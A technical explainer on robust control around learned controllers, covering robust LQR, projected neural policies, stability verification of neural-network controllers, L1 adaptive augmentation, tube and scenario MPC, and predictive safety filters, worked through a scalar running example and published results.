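The matrices A and B form the nominal linear model. The term w covers whatever that model leaves out, including nonlinear effects, and may depend on x and u in any way that satisfies the bound. C and D set how fast the bound grows with the state and the input.

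A continuous-time counterpart of the running example is ẋ = 0.1x + u + w with |w| ≤ 0.05|x|. The bound covers an error of up to 0.05 in the growth rate but not a steady wind, because the largest permitted w shrinks to zero as x does. Donti and colleagues handle disturbances that do not shrink with the state in a separate H-infinity version of their method.

The designer wants a gain K and a Lyapunov function V(x) = xᵀPx such that V̇ ≤ −αV for every permitted w, where α is the required decay rate. In the scalar example with V = x², the worst w adds 0.05|x| to the growth rate of |x|, so V̇ is at most 2(0.15 + K)x². With α = 0.1, any K ≤ −0.2 is enough.

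With many states, K and P are matrices and the designer has to find both at once. The first step is to remove the disturbance from the problem. It is enough to find a number λ ≥ 0 such that

V̇ + αV + λ(‖Cx + Du‖² − ‖w‖²) ≤ 0

for all x and w, with u = Kx. The bracket is non-negative for every permitted w, so V̇ + αV cannot be positive there. The expression is quadratic in x and w, which turns infinitely many disturbances into one condition on a matrix.

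That condition still contains products of the unknowns P and K, which would make it hard to solve. Substituting S = P⁻¹, Y = KS and ν = 1/λ gives

AS + SAᵀ + BY + YᵀBᵀ + αS + νGGᵀ + (1/ν)(CS + DY)ᵀ(CS + DY) ⪯ 0

where ⪯ 0 means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. A standard manipulation, the Schur complement, rewrites this as a condition on a larger matrix whose entries are all linear in S, Y and ν. Such a condition is a linear matrix inequality. The set of solutions is convex, so standard software can search it reliably for systems of reasonable size. The gain K = YS⁻¹ and the Lyapunov matrix P = S⁻¹ then come out of the same computation.

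Usually many gains satisfy the inequality. Robust LQR, a worst-case version of the linear-quadratic regulator, selects one by minimising tr(QS) + tr(R^½·Y·S⁻¹·Yᵀ·R^½). This represents the usual quadratic cost, in which Q weights the state and R weights the input. Schoellig and colleagues list robust LQR among the methods that suit a linear model fitted by regression, with norm bounds or ellipsoids on its coefficient errors.

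If the designer has intervals for the matrix entries instead of a norm bound, they only need to check one inequality at each extreme combination of values. The interval from 1.05 to 1.15 in the running example has two extremes, so it needs two checks. Each further uncertain entry doubles the number of checks, which is why Donti and colleagues used norm bounds for their cart-pole and quadrotor.

### A neural policy with the same guarantee

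Robust LQR guarantees that V decreases under u = Kx. In most states, many other inputs would also decrease V fast enough, and some may have a lower cost. Donti and colleagues use a neural network to choose among these inputs.

They first compute K and P by robust LQR. For a given state x, they then find the worst permitted disturbance, which is the one that pushes V up as fast as possible. An input u still achieves the required decay if

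2xᵀP(Ax + Bu) + 2‖GᵀPx‖·‖Cx + Du‖ ≤ −α·xᵀPx

The first term on the left is linear in u and the second is a multiple of a norm, so the set of inputs that satisfy the inequality is convex. The set always contains Kx, so it is not empty. Any proposed input therefore has exactly one nearest point in the set.

The network's proposal is û = Kx plus a learned correction. The policy applies û if it lies in the set, and the nearest point of the set otherwise. When the permitted error does not depend on the input (D = 0), the inequality reduces to ηᵀu ≤ ζ, with

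η = 2BᵀPx and ζ = −xᵀ(2PA + αP)x − 2‖GᵀPx‖·‖Cx‖

The nearest point then has a closed form:

u = û − ReLU((ηᵀû − ζ)/(ηᵀη))·η

ReLU(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, is one of the most common building blocks of neural networks, so the whole safety correction is one extra layer with a single ReLU unit.

In the scalar example at x = 0.8, with P = 1 and α = 0.1, η is 1.6 and ζ is −0.256. If the network outputs u = 0, the formula subtracts 0.1 × 1.6 and the policy applies −0.16, which is −0.2x. If the network outputs −0.3, the policy applies −0.3 unchanged.

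When D is not zero, there is no such formula, so Donti and colleagues find the nearest point with an iterative solver and compute its derivatives from the equations that the solution satisfies. In both cases gradients can pass through the correction, so training optimises the corrected policy rather than the raw network. For a policy with a single control input, however, the gradient is zero whenever the correction is active. In the scalar example, every proposal above −0.2x is corrected to −0.2x, so a small change in the proposal has no effect.

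The guarantee comes from the correction, so it holds for any network weights, even untrained ones. It does not cover input limits, and in the scalar example the formula would leave a proposal of −100 unchanged. To meet state limits, the designer has to find an ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ c that fits inside them and start the system within it. The state then stays in the ellipsoid because V never increases.

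### Results in five simulated domains

Donti and colleagues tested the method on two randomly generated systems, a cart-pole, a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, and a small electricity grid with storage and solar power. They trained two versions of the corrected policy, one with PPO and one with a planner that knew the true dynamics. All training used ordinary disturbances. For the worst-case test, they optimised a separate disturbance within the assumed bound against each trained policy.

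The table gives the average quadratic cost over 50 runs, first under ordinary and then under adversarial disturbances. Lower is better, and costs are comparable only within a row. RARL is reinforcement learning against an adversary that learns to disturb the policy during training.

| Domain | PPO | Robust LQR | RARL | Corrected planner | Corrected PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random system, D = 0 | 21 / unstable | 253 / 1009 | 27 / unstable | 69 / 1111 | 33 / 2321 |
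| Random system, D ≠ 0 | 82 / unstable | 199 / 1900 | 147 / unstable | 69 / 1855 | 80 / 1669 |
| Cart-pole | 7.2 / 172.1 | 10.2 / 42.2 | 8.3 / 41.2 | 9.7 / 50.0 | 8.4 / 16.3 |
| Quadrotor | 7.7 / 137.6 | 13.8 / 64.8 | 12.2 / 63.1 | 11.0 / 25.7 | 8.3 / 26.5 |
| Microgrid | 0.61 / unstable | 0.73 / 0.99 | 0.67 / 2.17 | 0.61 / 7.68 | 0.61 / 8.91 |

Under ordinary disturbances, corrected PPO had 16% to 87% lower costs than robust LQR in every domain. Its costs were little higher than those of plain PPO, except on the first random system. Under adversarial disturbances, both corrected policies remained stable in every domain, while plain PPO became unstable in three and had very high costs in the other two.

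The guarantee covers stability but not cost. Corrected PPO stayed stable under the adversarial disturbance on the microgrid, but its cost was nine times that of robust LQR, and on the first random system it was more than double. The proof only sets a minimum rate at which V must decrease, and training under ordinary disturbances doesn't teach the network to keep costs low under extreme ones. In these two domains, an engineer who cares mainly about performance in bad conditions would have done better with robust LQR.

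Although RARL has no proven guarantee, it matched robust LQR under adversarial disturbances on the cart-pole and the quadrotor, and its loss on the microgrid was about a quarter of corrected PPO's. But it became unstable on both random systems, and an engineer could not have predicted from the training which domains it would fail on.

In the H-infinity version, the correction raised PPO's cost from 114 to 125 under ordinary disturbances and from 143 to 158 under adversarial ones. No method became unstable there, so the correction restricted the policy without preventing a failure.

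The time the correction adds depends heavily on D. On the quadrotor, where the closed form applies, it lengthened PPO training from 131 to 159 minutes. On the cart-pole, which needs the iterative solver, it lengthened training from 87 to 690 minutes. Running the 50 test episodes took 13 seconds with the correction and 0.8 seconds without it, while a robust predictive controller, which solves an optimisation problem at every step, took 647 seconds.

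For the cart-pole and quadrotor, the proof relies on approximate bounds. Donti and colleagues fitted C and D to the linearisation error on a grid of 50 points per variable, so the error could exceed the bound between grid points. They chose the region for this fit from states that an ordinary linear controller had visited. The proof also assumes that the policy acts continuously, but the simulated policies updated their inputs every 0.01 to 0.05 seconds. Every adversarial disturbance in the tests stayed within the assumed bound, so the tests don't show what happens when the bound is wrong, as it was for many of Kushwaha and Biron's trained policies.

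These results date from 2020, and even then Donti and colleagues called the domains simple by the standards of reinforcement learning. None had more than six states, and none was tested on hardware. Their method also keeps the quadratic V from robust LQR, which can exclude good inputs that a better-shaped function would allow. Later methods learn the function too. For instance, *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (2026) trains a second network as a Lyapunov function alongside the policy, and aims for a guarantee that holds with a certain probability given finite data. A worst-case proof with a learned function requires a separate check after training.

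### Testing a trained network

An engineer may also want to know whether a finished network is safe to use. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Ducard and Onder, 2025) notes that deciding whether the control loop is stable is in general NP-hard, even if the network has a single neuron. Practical tests therefore leave some cases undecided. Passing one proves that the loop is stable, but a stable loop may fail if the test is too coarse.

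Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, replace each neuron's nonlinear function by bounds on its slope. Many networks use the function tanh, whose graph lies between the horizontal axis and the line of slope 1. For an input v and output φ(v), the sector from α to β is the condition

(φ(v) − αv)·(βv − φ(v)) ≥ 0

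For tanh, this holds everywhere with α = 0 and β = 1. The condition is quadratic, so it can enter a linear matrix inequality as the disturbance bound did for robust LQR.

A one-neuron policy for the running example, u = −0.5·tanh(1.2x), shows why the range of v matters. Its output always stays within the motor's limit. The sector from 0 to 1 allows any policy between u = 0 and u = −0.6x. Since the loop is unstable with u = 0, the test fails. The failure is justified, because the motor is too weak to bring the nominal system back from any state beyond 5.

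Within the limits |x| ≤ 1, the neuron's input v stays between −1.2 and 1.2, where tanh(v) is greater than 0.69v for positive v. The policy's output now lies between −0.42x and −0.6x. In the worst case, with a = 1.15, each step multiplies the state by at most 0.73, so the loop is stable. From x = 1 with the largest disturbance, the next state is at most 0.78, so the safety limit also holds.

For larger networks, Yin and colleagues choose a range for the inputs of the first layer and propagate it through the network to get a range, and hence a sector, for every neuron. They then solve a linear matrix inequality for a matrix P and one non-negative weight per neuron. A further inequality keeps the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1 within the chosen first-layer range, so the sectors are valid wherever the proof uses them. Every run that starts in the ellipsoid then converges to the target. An extended version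 of the test also allows for model errors, and they applied it to steering a vehicle with an uncertain actuator.

### Where the bounds become too loose

Bounding each neuron separately discards the relations between neurons. Suppose a network contains the terms 5·tanh(x) and −5·tanh(x), which cancel exactly. For |x| ≤ 1, the sector bound on each neuron only places tanh(x) between 0.76x and x. The test must therefore allow for one neuron at the top of its sector and the other at the bottom, which would make the pair contribute up to 1.2x in either direction. This spurious contribution is enough to make the test fail on a loop that actually multiplies the state by 0.5.

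Large networks are also hard to test. In *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) ran a full test of this kind on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. It worked for networks with 60 layers of 50 neurons each but ran out of memory at 80 layers. A simpler test represents the whole network by the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input, and applies the small-gain condition. This test works for very deep networks but ignores how the network and the machine interact.

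Wang and colleagues developed a compromise between the full test and small-gain tests, whose main inequality depends only on the widths of the last two layers. They compared the tests on a simulated spacecraft docking manoeuvre with thrusters up to 5% stronger or weaker than modelled. Each test bounded how much differences in thrust disturbance could be amplified into differences in the spacecraft's motion. The full test gave a bound of 1.15, the best small-gain test 1.79, and the new method 1.23. On an artificial system with a 5,000-layer network, the new method gave 6.92 and the small-gain test 7.61.

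The docking controller was a linear-quadratic regulator with a neural correction. This structure matters because Wang and colleagues' slope bounds are valid for all inputs and include a slope of zero, so the test can succeed only if the rest of the loop is stable without the network. A network that has to stabilise an unstable machine by itself, like the one-neuron policy above, would always fail. Memory is a less serious obstacle for many controllers, since the docking network, with only two hidden layers of 256 neurons, was small enough for the full test.

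The test is looser still for nonlinear machines, because it must also bound the machine's own nonlinearities. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, measured the effect on a simulated pendulum with limited torque. They compared the linear matrix inequality with a branch-and-bound verifier, which divides the set of states into boxes and bounds the actual equations on each box. With the same controller and storage function, the verifier certified a region 51 times as large, so the difference came from the inequality's quadratic bounds on the sine function, the torque limit and the network.

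Junnarkar and colleagues then trained the controller and the storage function together on states where the required condition failed or came closest to failing. This made the certified region 78 times as large as the original. The largest region in which a search found no counterexamples was only about 5% larger than the certified one, so a better verifier could have enlarged the certified region only slightly for that controller and storage function.

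They kept quadratic constraints for uncertainty that has no known equation. In a second experiment, an unknown effect could add or subtract up to 25% of the applied torque. The verifier certified an area 7.6 times as large as the matrix inequality did, and 10.2 times as large after joint training.

The larger regions took much longer to compute. Solving the matrix inequality took about two seconds, while the verifier took 9 minutes in the first experiment and 21 in the second. With joint training, the totals rose to 32 and 115 minutes. The controller had only eight neurons, and the closed loop had only four states. The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of states.

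## Compensating for modelling error around a trained policy

An engineer who cannot verify a trained policy and does not want to retrain it can leave it unchanged and add a second, much simpler controller. This controller estimates how far the real system departs from the nominal model and adds an input that cancels the difference, so that the policy acts on roughly the dynamics it was trained on.

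*Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Policies with L1 Adaptive Control* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) adds L1 adaptive control to a trained policy to compensate for modelling error. Engineers had earlier flight-tested L1 adaptive control with conventional controllers.

### How L1 augmentation works

The nominal model must have the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, so that the input enters linearly. Cheng and colleagues collect everything the model gets wrong, from a weak motor to wind, in one term σ, and the real system then follows ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u + σ. In each sampling interval of length T, the L1 controller takes four steps:

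1. It predicts the state x̂ from the nominal model, the applied input and the latest error estimate σ̂, using dx̂/dt = f(x) + g(x)u + σ̂ − λ(x̂ − x), where λ is a positive constant.
2. It compares the prediction with the measured state and sets σ̂ = −λ/(e^(λT) − 1)·(x̂ − x). This value cancels the effect of the current prediction error by the next sample, so the next prediction error depends only on σ during the interval.
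3. It takes the part of σ̂ that acts through the input and smooths it with a low-pass filter, which passes slow changes and blocks fast ones.
4. It subtracts the result from the policy's output.

In *Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Policies with L1 Adaptive Control* (2021), an extended version of the same work, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues prove that the estimation error after the first interval approaches zero as T approaches zero. The proof assumes noise-free measurements and a modelling error that changes at a bounded rate.

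In the running example, a one-step version of the controller is

d̂(k) = x(k) − 1.1·x(k−1) − u(k−1)

v(k) = (1 − α)·v(k−1) + α·d̂(k)

u(k) = π(x(k)) − v(k)

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the filter responds. Take the policy that earns the most reward on the nominal model by steering the state to 1, u = 1 − 1.1x, and let the real system have a = 1.15 and a steady w = 0.05. Without a correction, the state settles at about 1.105. With α = 1, it goes from 1 to 1.10, then to 1.005 and 0.995, and settles at 1.

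### What the filter trades off

With α = 1 there is no smoothing, which works well against a steady wind. But if a is exactly 1.1 and the wind alternates between 0.05 and −0.05, each correction arrives one step late, when the wind has reversed, and doubles the error from 0.05 to 0.10. With α = 0.2 the error grows only to about 0.056, but the filter needs ten steps to remove 89% of a steady wind.

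Delays limit the bandwidth further. Suppose the motor in the running example responds one step late and the model omits this delay. On its own, the policy u = −0.5x still stabilises the nominal system. Adding the correction with α = 1 makes the loop unstable, because the controller treats the late response as a disturbance and reacts to it. Reducing α to 0.2 makes the loop stable again.

The filter distinguishes L1 control from older adaptive schemes. *Design and Analysis of a Novel L1 Adaptive Control Architecture* shows that as the estimator becomes faster, the delay a standard adaptive controller can tolerate falls to zero, but the delay an L1 controller can tolerate does not. An engineer can therefore run the estimator as fast as the computer allows and use the filter to set how much of the estimate reaches the motors. Raising the filter's bandwidth still reduces robustness, as *Input-Delay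 Compensation in a Robust Adaptive Control Framework* (2016) points out. Cheng and colleagues had to lower the bandwidth on real hardware to stop a balancing arm from vibrating.

### Errors that the input cannot cancel

The running example has one state and one input, so the input can oppose any error directly. Most machines have more states than inputs, so their inputs cannot directly oppose every error. An error is called matched if it enters the dynamics through the same channels as the inputs, and unmatched otherwise.

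*L1Quad* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) separates matched from unmatched disturbances for a quadrotor, whose propellers produce a thrust along the body's vertical axis and three turning moments. The effects of extra payload, a drained battery and a chipped propeller are matched because they change the thrust or moments that the controller commands. A sideways gust is partly unmatched because the quadrotor has to tilt before its thrust can oppose the gust. The L1 controller estimates the unmatched part but leaves it out of the correction.

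The correction also depends on which way the input acts, and Cheng and colleagues assume the designer knows this. A model fitted to data can get it wrong. Kushwaha and Biron's quadrotor model, fitted to weakly excited data, had the wrong sign for one motor, and a correction computed from such a model would act in the wrong direction.

### Tests in simulation and on hardware

In the first test by Cheng and colleagues, a policy had to swing up and balance a pole on a cart. They trained it with PILCO, which learns a model from little data and optimises the policy on that model. The nominal cart weighed 0.5 kg and the nominal pole was 0.6 m long. With L1 augmentation, the policy consistently succeeded even when they raised the cart's mass to 3 kg or shortened the pole to 0.2 m.

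A further test varied the cart mass, pole mass and pole length together in ten random combinations, with masses between 0.1 and 5 kg. The augmented policy succeeded much more often than the policy alone. In the extended version of this test, the augmented policy failed in only two of the ten cases. Both involved large changes in the pole's mass, which cause unmatched errors.

The second test used a simulated quadrotor with 12 states that had to fly to a target point. Cheng and colleagues ran ten random cases for each of three perturbations:

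| Perturbation | Result with augmentation |
|---|---|
| Two propellers at 50–100% of normal effectiveness | Close to the ideal path |
| Mass and inertia 2 to 5 times nominal | Close to the ideal path |
| Horizontal wind | Better than without, but not close to ideal |

The results fit the distinction between matched and unmatched errors. They are weaker evidence about learned policies, because the quadrotor's policy came from trajectory optimisation on the exact nominal equations. The L1 controller also used the exact nominal equations in both tests, so it had to correct only the errors the experimenters introduced. The actuators must also be strong enough to make the corrections, since a quadrotor with five times the mass needs five times the thrust to hover.

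The extended version adds tests on a real two-link arm with a motor only at the first joint. Cheng and colleagues tested three policies in six conditions, including a weaker motor, added weights and a rubber band pulling on the arm. Augmentation raised the number of conditions in which the policy succeeded from two to six for PILCO and from two to five for SAC. A third policy, trained with SAC on randomised masses and motor strengths, succeeded in five conditions without augmentation and in all six with it. In these tests, randomised training made SAC about as robust as augmentation did, but it took many more training episodes, and wider parameter ranges produced worse policies.

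If no equations are available, the L1 controller can use a learned model. *Robust Model Based Reinforcement Learning Using L1 Adaptive Control* (Sung, Karumanchi and colleagues, 2024) approximates a neural model by one that is linear in the input, and updates the approximation whenever it differs too much from the network's prediction. The policies were trained without noise and tested with noise in the inputs. Adding the L1 controller raised the average reward from 251 to 331 on a simulated swimmer and from 199 to 623 on a one-legged hopper, although the hopper's results varied widely between runs. With sensor noise instead, adding the controller slightly lowered the swimmer's reward, from 338 to 331. Sung and colleagues stress that the augmented policy's performance still depends on how well the original policy and model perform.

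Some newer work also changes the training. *PACE* (2026) trains a policy for legged robots with the disturbance estimator in the loop and gives the policy the estimate as an extra observation.

### No enforcement of state limits

L1 augmentation makes the real system behave like the nominal one, whether or not the nominal behaviour is safe. A policy that hits a wall in the simulator would also hit it in reality if the correction were perfect.

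The correction can also come too late. In the running example, the augmented state settled at 1, but it had already reached 1.10 on the first step, before the controller had any error to measure. Input limits are a further problem because the policy u = −0.5x already uses the motor's full strength at x = 1, leaving none for a correction in the same direction.

With a suitable base controller, a designer can at least bound the deviation from a desired trajectory. Wu and colleagues prove that their quadrotor stays within a tube of radius ρ around the desired trajectory, so a planner can keep that trajectory at least ρ away from every limit. *Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2020) derives a similar tube.

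The proof requires a sufficiently high filter bandwidth, a short sampling interval and a small enough unmatched error. It also requires a known Lyapunov function for the base controller, which in this case is a conventional controller. No such function is available for most neural policies, and Cheng and colleagues offer experiments instead of a proof for the whole loop.

### A robust controller with a learned correction

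The roles can also be reversed, with a robust controller flying the vehicle and a learned policy improving its performance. Zuo, Liu and Ahmad (2023), in *Autonomous Blimp Control via H∞ Robust Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on a simulated blimp, which is slow, hard to model and easily blown off course. They computed H-infinity controllers for simple linear models of the blimp's motion and mixed their output with that of a PPO policy:

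u = q·u_H + (1 − q)·u_RL

The H-infinity controller flies alone when q = 1, and the policy flies alone when q = 0. Varying q at random during training taught the policy to work with any mixture of the two. The policy never learned to fly the course without an added penalty for disagreeing strongly with the base controller.

The test course was a rising coil of 15 waypoints, with winds up to half the blimp's top speed and buoyancy up to 7% above or below normal. With a conventional PID controller as the base, three to eight of the nine runs in each condition failed, while none failed with the H-infinity base. At q = 0.5, the combination finished the course 28% faster than the H-infinity controller alone but used 31% more control effort.

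The policy trained with the H-infinity base also completed every run at q = 0, where the H-infinity controller had no influence, so some of the benefit must have come from steadier training. Zuo and colleagues found that adding wind during training made the results worse, and recommend leaving it out. But they repeated each of these training comparisons only three times.

Their stability argument is less convincing than the flights. They treat the policy's contribution as an input error that the H-infinity controller must tolerate, and conclude that the blimp remains stable for any q ≥ 0, even if the policy always commands the opposite of the base controller. In that case the mixed input is (2q − 1)·u_H, which has the opposite sign to u_H whenever q is below 0.5. Their mistake is to use the error tolerance at 10 radians per second, where it is 33.34. For slow inputs the same design tolerates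 a relative error of only about 0.7, which would require q to be at least 0.65. The bound therefore gives no worst-case guarantee at the average q of 0.3 that they recommend for the blimp.

Restricting the size of the learned correction also protects the base controller. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) did this on a six-joint robot arm in *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation*. A predictive controller moves the arm, and a disturbance observer, which works much like the L1 estimator, cancels slow errors, because its filter passes only those up to about 1.8 Hz. A PPO policy learns to cancel what remains, including faster vibrations and friction.

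Kim and colleagues limit the policy's output so that the tracking error stays within a fixed radius whatever the policy proposes. On the real arm, the policy reduced the tracking error by 27.8%, and by 38.0% when the arm's base vibrated in a way not seen in training. The guarantee requires the base controller to be stable in a region around the desired motion. They assume that this region exists, because computing it for such an arm is intractable.

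### When a safety filter and an adaptive term conflict

Since neither arrangement enforces state limits, a designer may add a safety filter. But the adaptive term can compensate for the filter's changes to the input as if they were a modelling error. Suppose the policy in the running example proposes u = −0.1 and the filter changes it to −0.2. If the predictor still uses −0.1, the next state is 0.10 lower than predicted. With α = 1, the correction raises the next proposed input by 0.10, towards the limit. If the filter keeps applying −0.2, the correction grows by another 0.10 at every step.

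Raguse, Kracke and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty*, dealt with this conflict on a simulated aircraft. A model-based controller stabilises the aircraft, and a PPO policy adjusts the estimates of the modelling error. They see little reason to learn the main controller too, because a designer with a nominal model can build a stabilising controller directly. That argument is strongest for tasks such as holding an attitude, where a conventional design is straightforward.

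The policy is meant to make the aircraft follow a reference model of the desired response. Raguse and colleagues also subtract the filter's change to the input from the reference model, a technique called pseudo control hedging. The aircraft and the reference then deviate together, so there is no error for the policy to correct. The equivalent in the running example is to give the predictor the motor's actual input of −0.2.

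They compared the versions on one simulated flight. The model-based controller alone exceeded the 30° roll limit and followed the pitch command poorly. With the learned term, the filter and hedging, the aircraft tracked its commands closely except when following them would have broken a limit. Without hedging, the learned estimates grew to their permitted maximum.

The filter also needs a margin for modelling error, which a disturbance observer can reduce by estimating that error. Once the observer has settled, its estimate is off by at most the error's maximum rate of change divided by the observer's gain. If the error changes by at most 0.1 per second and the gain is 10 per second, the margin has to cover only 0.01, however large the error is. The designer still has to know a bound on how fast the error can change, and allow extra margin until the observer settles.

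## Predictive control with safety margins

Model predictive control (MPC) includes the state and input limits in its calculation, whereas the gains and corrections described so far leave them to a separate check. At every time step, the controller measures the state and uses a model to search for the best sequence of inputs that breaks no limit over the next N steps (the horizon). It applies only the first input, then repeats the search from the next measurement.

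Ordinary MPC treats its model as exact. With a reward for large x, it would hold the running example at x = 1 and let the state reach 1.10 in the worst case, like the policy trained on the nominal model. Robust MPC plans within tighter limits to leave a margin for modelling error. The same calculation can also serve as a safety filter around a learned policy.

### Tube MPC step by step

Tube MPC, which Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl (2017), in *Model Predictive Control*, treat at textbook length, combines a plan for the nominal model with a feedback law that keeps the real state near the plan. In the running example, with the lumped error bound |d| ≤ 0.10 and a feedback gain of −0.6, it works as follows:

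1. The controller plans states z and inputs v that follow the nominal model, z(k+1) = 1.1·z(k) + v(k).
2. It applies u = v − 0.6(x − z), which pushes the real state x back towards the planned state z.
3. The deviation e = x − z then follows e(k+1) = 0.5·e(k) + d(k). Even if every error has the worst sign, the deviation cannot exceed 0.10 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 0.20. The real state therefore stays in a tube of radius 0.20 around the plan.
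4. The designer tightens the limits on the plan to make room for the tube. The planned state must satisfy |z| ≤ 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. The feedback can use up to 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12 of the input, which leaves |v| ≤ 0.38 for the plan.
5. The plan must end in a terminal set, where a simple known law can keep it within the tightened limits forever.

When the reward favors large x, the best plan holds z at 0.80 with v = −0.08. If the real state has drifted to 1, the top of the tube, the controller applies −0.08 − 0.12 = −0.20. In the worst case, the next state is 1.15 − 0.20 + 0.05 = 1.00, which is exactly the limit.

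The feedback in step 2 keeps the tube small. Without it, the deviation could reach 1.1^k − 1 after k steps. This exceeds 1 at step 8, so no plan of eight or more steps could satisfy the limits.

The designer computes the tube in advance, so the search at each step is hardly bigger than in ordinary MPC. *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control* (Raković and Mayne, 2005) shows that for a linear system with a quadratic cost, this search remains a quadratic program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly.

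### Why the next plan always exists

A controller that finds a plan now might find none at the next step. Suppose the motor in the running example could supply only 0.15. The reserve of 0.12 would leave the plan an input of 0.03, which can hold z only up to 0.30, where the natural growth of 0.1z is also 0.03. A five-step plan that ends at 0.50 respects every tightened limit, but z would then pass 0.80 within another ten steps, whatever the inputs. The terminal set rules out this plan by requiring it to end within |z| ≤ 0.30. With the actual motor, the plan can use 0.38 and needs only 0.08 to hold z at 0.80, so the interval |z| ≤ 0.80 can serve as the terminal set.

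If the terminal set is correct, a valid plan at one step guarantees that a valid plan exists at every later step. Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility. After one step, the real state lies within the tube around z(1), whatever the error was, so the controller can drop the first step of the old plan, keep the rest, and add one step with the terminal law. The kept part already satisfies the tightened limits, and the added step stays in the terminal set. The new plan is therefore valid, and the same argument applies at each later step.

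The controller can search for a better plan than the shifted one. In *Robust model predictive control of constrained linear systems with bounded disturbances* (2005), it also chooses where the new plan starts, but the real state must lie within the tube around that point.

### When the margins use up the limits

A larger error bound widens the tube and leaves less room for the plan. With the gain of −0.6, the running example gives:

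| Error bound | Tube radius | Largest planned state | Largest planned input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | none |

At a bound of 0.40, the plan can only just hold z = 0.20, because cancelling the growth there takes the full 0.02. At 0.50, the feedback alone may need an input of 0.60, which the motor cannot supply, so no plan exists. The solver then returns "infeasible", even if errors of that size would rarely occur on the real machine.

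Some of this conservatism comes from the choice of gain. With a gain of −1.1, the feedback cancels each deviation in one step, so the tube radius equals the error bound. The plan may then go up to 0.90 at a bound of 0.10, which reproduces the earlier design u = 0.9 − 1.1x, and up to 0.60 at a bound of 0.40. But the stronger gain makes the controller less robust to effects the designer left out of the model. For example, if the motor responds one step late, the loop is still stable with a gain of −0.6 but unstable with −1.1. No gain helps at a bound of 0.50, because no policy can withstand a bound above about 0.45.

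The designer can also tighten the limits gradually. If the plan starts at the measured state, the tube's radius is 0.10 after one step, 0.15 after two and 0.175 after three, so the early part of the plan needs less margin. Rawlings and colleagues point out that such time-varying limits make tube MPC less conservative.

The tube is much harder to compute for nonlinear machines, because the deviation does not depend only on its previous value and the error. Rawlings and colleagues replace the fixed gain with a second predictive controller that steers the real state towards the plan. They simulated a chemical reactor under 100 random disturbance sequences. The runs stayed closer together than with ordinary MPC, but the reactor moved somewhat more slowly to its new operating point because the plan had to keep some coolant flow in reserve.

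### Scenario MPC

Scenario MPC uses sampled error sequences instead of a tube. The designer draws many sequences from data or an assumed distribution, and the controller looks for a plan that respects the limits in all of them. This works for errors of any shape, but the solver has to handle every limit once per sample. Rawlings and colleagues estimate that a nonlinear problem can easily need several thousand samples, which can mean more than a million constraints in process control. Checking every extreme case instead is rarely practical, because two extreme errors at each of 20 steps already produce more than a million sequences.

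The guarantee is weaker than a tube's. Suppose the controller in the running example draws 99 errors at each step and picks the largest input that keeps the next state below 1 for all of them. A new error from the same distribution has a 1 in 100 chance of exceeding all 99. Over 100 steps, as in the earlier example, a 1% risk per step leads to a violation in most runs. If the real errors follow a different distribution, the risk per step could be higher.

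An error outside the samples can also break recursive feasibility by taking the state to a point from which no plan exists. *Constraint-Tightening and Stability in Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2015) describes the same problem for controllers that tighten the limits only enough to make violations unlikely. It adds a constraint on the first step to ensure that a plan still exists after every possible disturbance. This again requires a worst-case bound, but only for one step.

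*Tube-enhanced Multi-stage MPC for Flexible Robust Control of Constrained Linear Systems* (2020) combines samples and tubes. Its controller plans separately for selected values of some uncertainties and covers the rest with a tube. Covering more of the uncertainty with separate plans reduces the constraint tightening but increases the computation.

### A safety filter that looks ahead

Predictive control can protect a learned policy without replacing it. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, proposed a predictive safety filter that leaves the task to the policy and searches only for a safe backup plan. At each step it solves

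minimise ‖u(0) − u_policy‖

over all plans that start at the measured state, satisfy the tightened limits and end in a terminal safe set. If a backup plan exists after the proposed input, the minimum is zero and the filter leaves the input unchanged. Otherwise it applies the nearest input that has a backup plan.

The earlier policy u = 1 − 1.1x aims for a state of 1. At x = 0.9 it outputs 0.01, but the tightened limit for the next predicted state is 0.90, so the filter applies −0.09 instead. The backup plan then continues through 0.85 and 0.825 towards 0.80. An input of −0.20 would have given a predicted state of 0.79, and the filter would have left it unchanged. With no modelling error, the filtered system stays at 0.90, while tube MPC with the gain of −0.6 and constant margins would hold it at 0.80.

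Wabersich and Zeilinger allow terminal sets that don't guarantee a new plan at every step, so they add two fallbacks. If the filter finds no plan over the full horizon, it searches for a shorter one over the steps remaining in the last successful plan. Once those steps run out, the system has reached the terminal set and a known safe controller takes over. Because their model comes from data, the tube contains the real state only with a chosen probability, and the safety guarantee holds with that same probability.

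This filter has a simpler job than a full controller because it only has to keep the machine safe, not perform the task well. It can supervise any policy, or even a human driver. Schoellig and colleagues add that the terminal set can be small and simple, because the search extends the protected region well beyond it. However, the filter must solve an optimisation problem at every step. This is a quadratic program for a linear model with linear constraints, but a nonlinear model makes the problem nonconvex and harder to solve reliably.

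### Switching to a backup controller

Model predictive shielding avoids this optimisation. As Schoellig and colleagues describe it, the shield simulates one step with the policy's proposed action, followed by a fixed backup policy from the resulting state. The shield allows the proposed action if the backup policy keeps the simulated system safe, and otherwise uses the backup policy.

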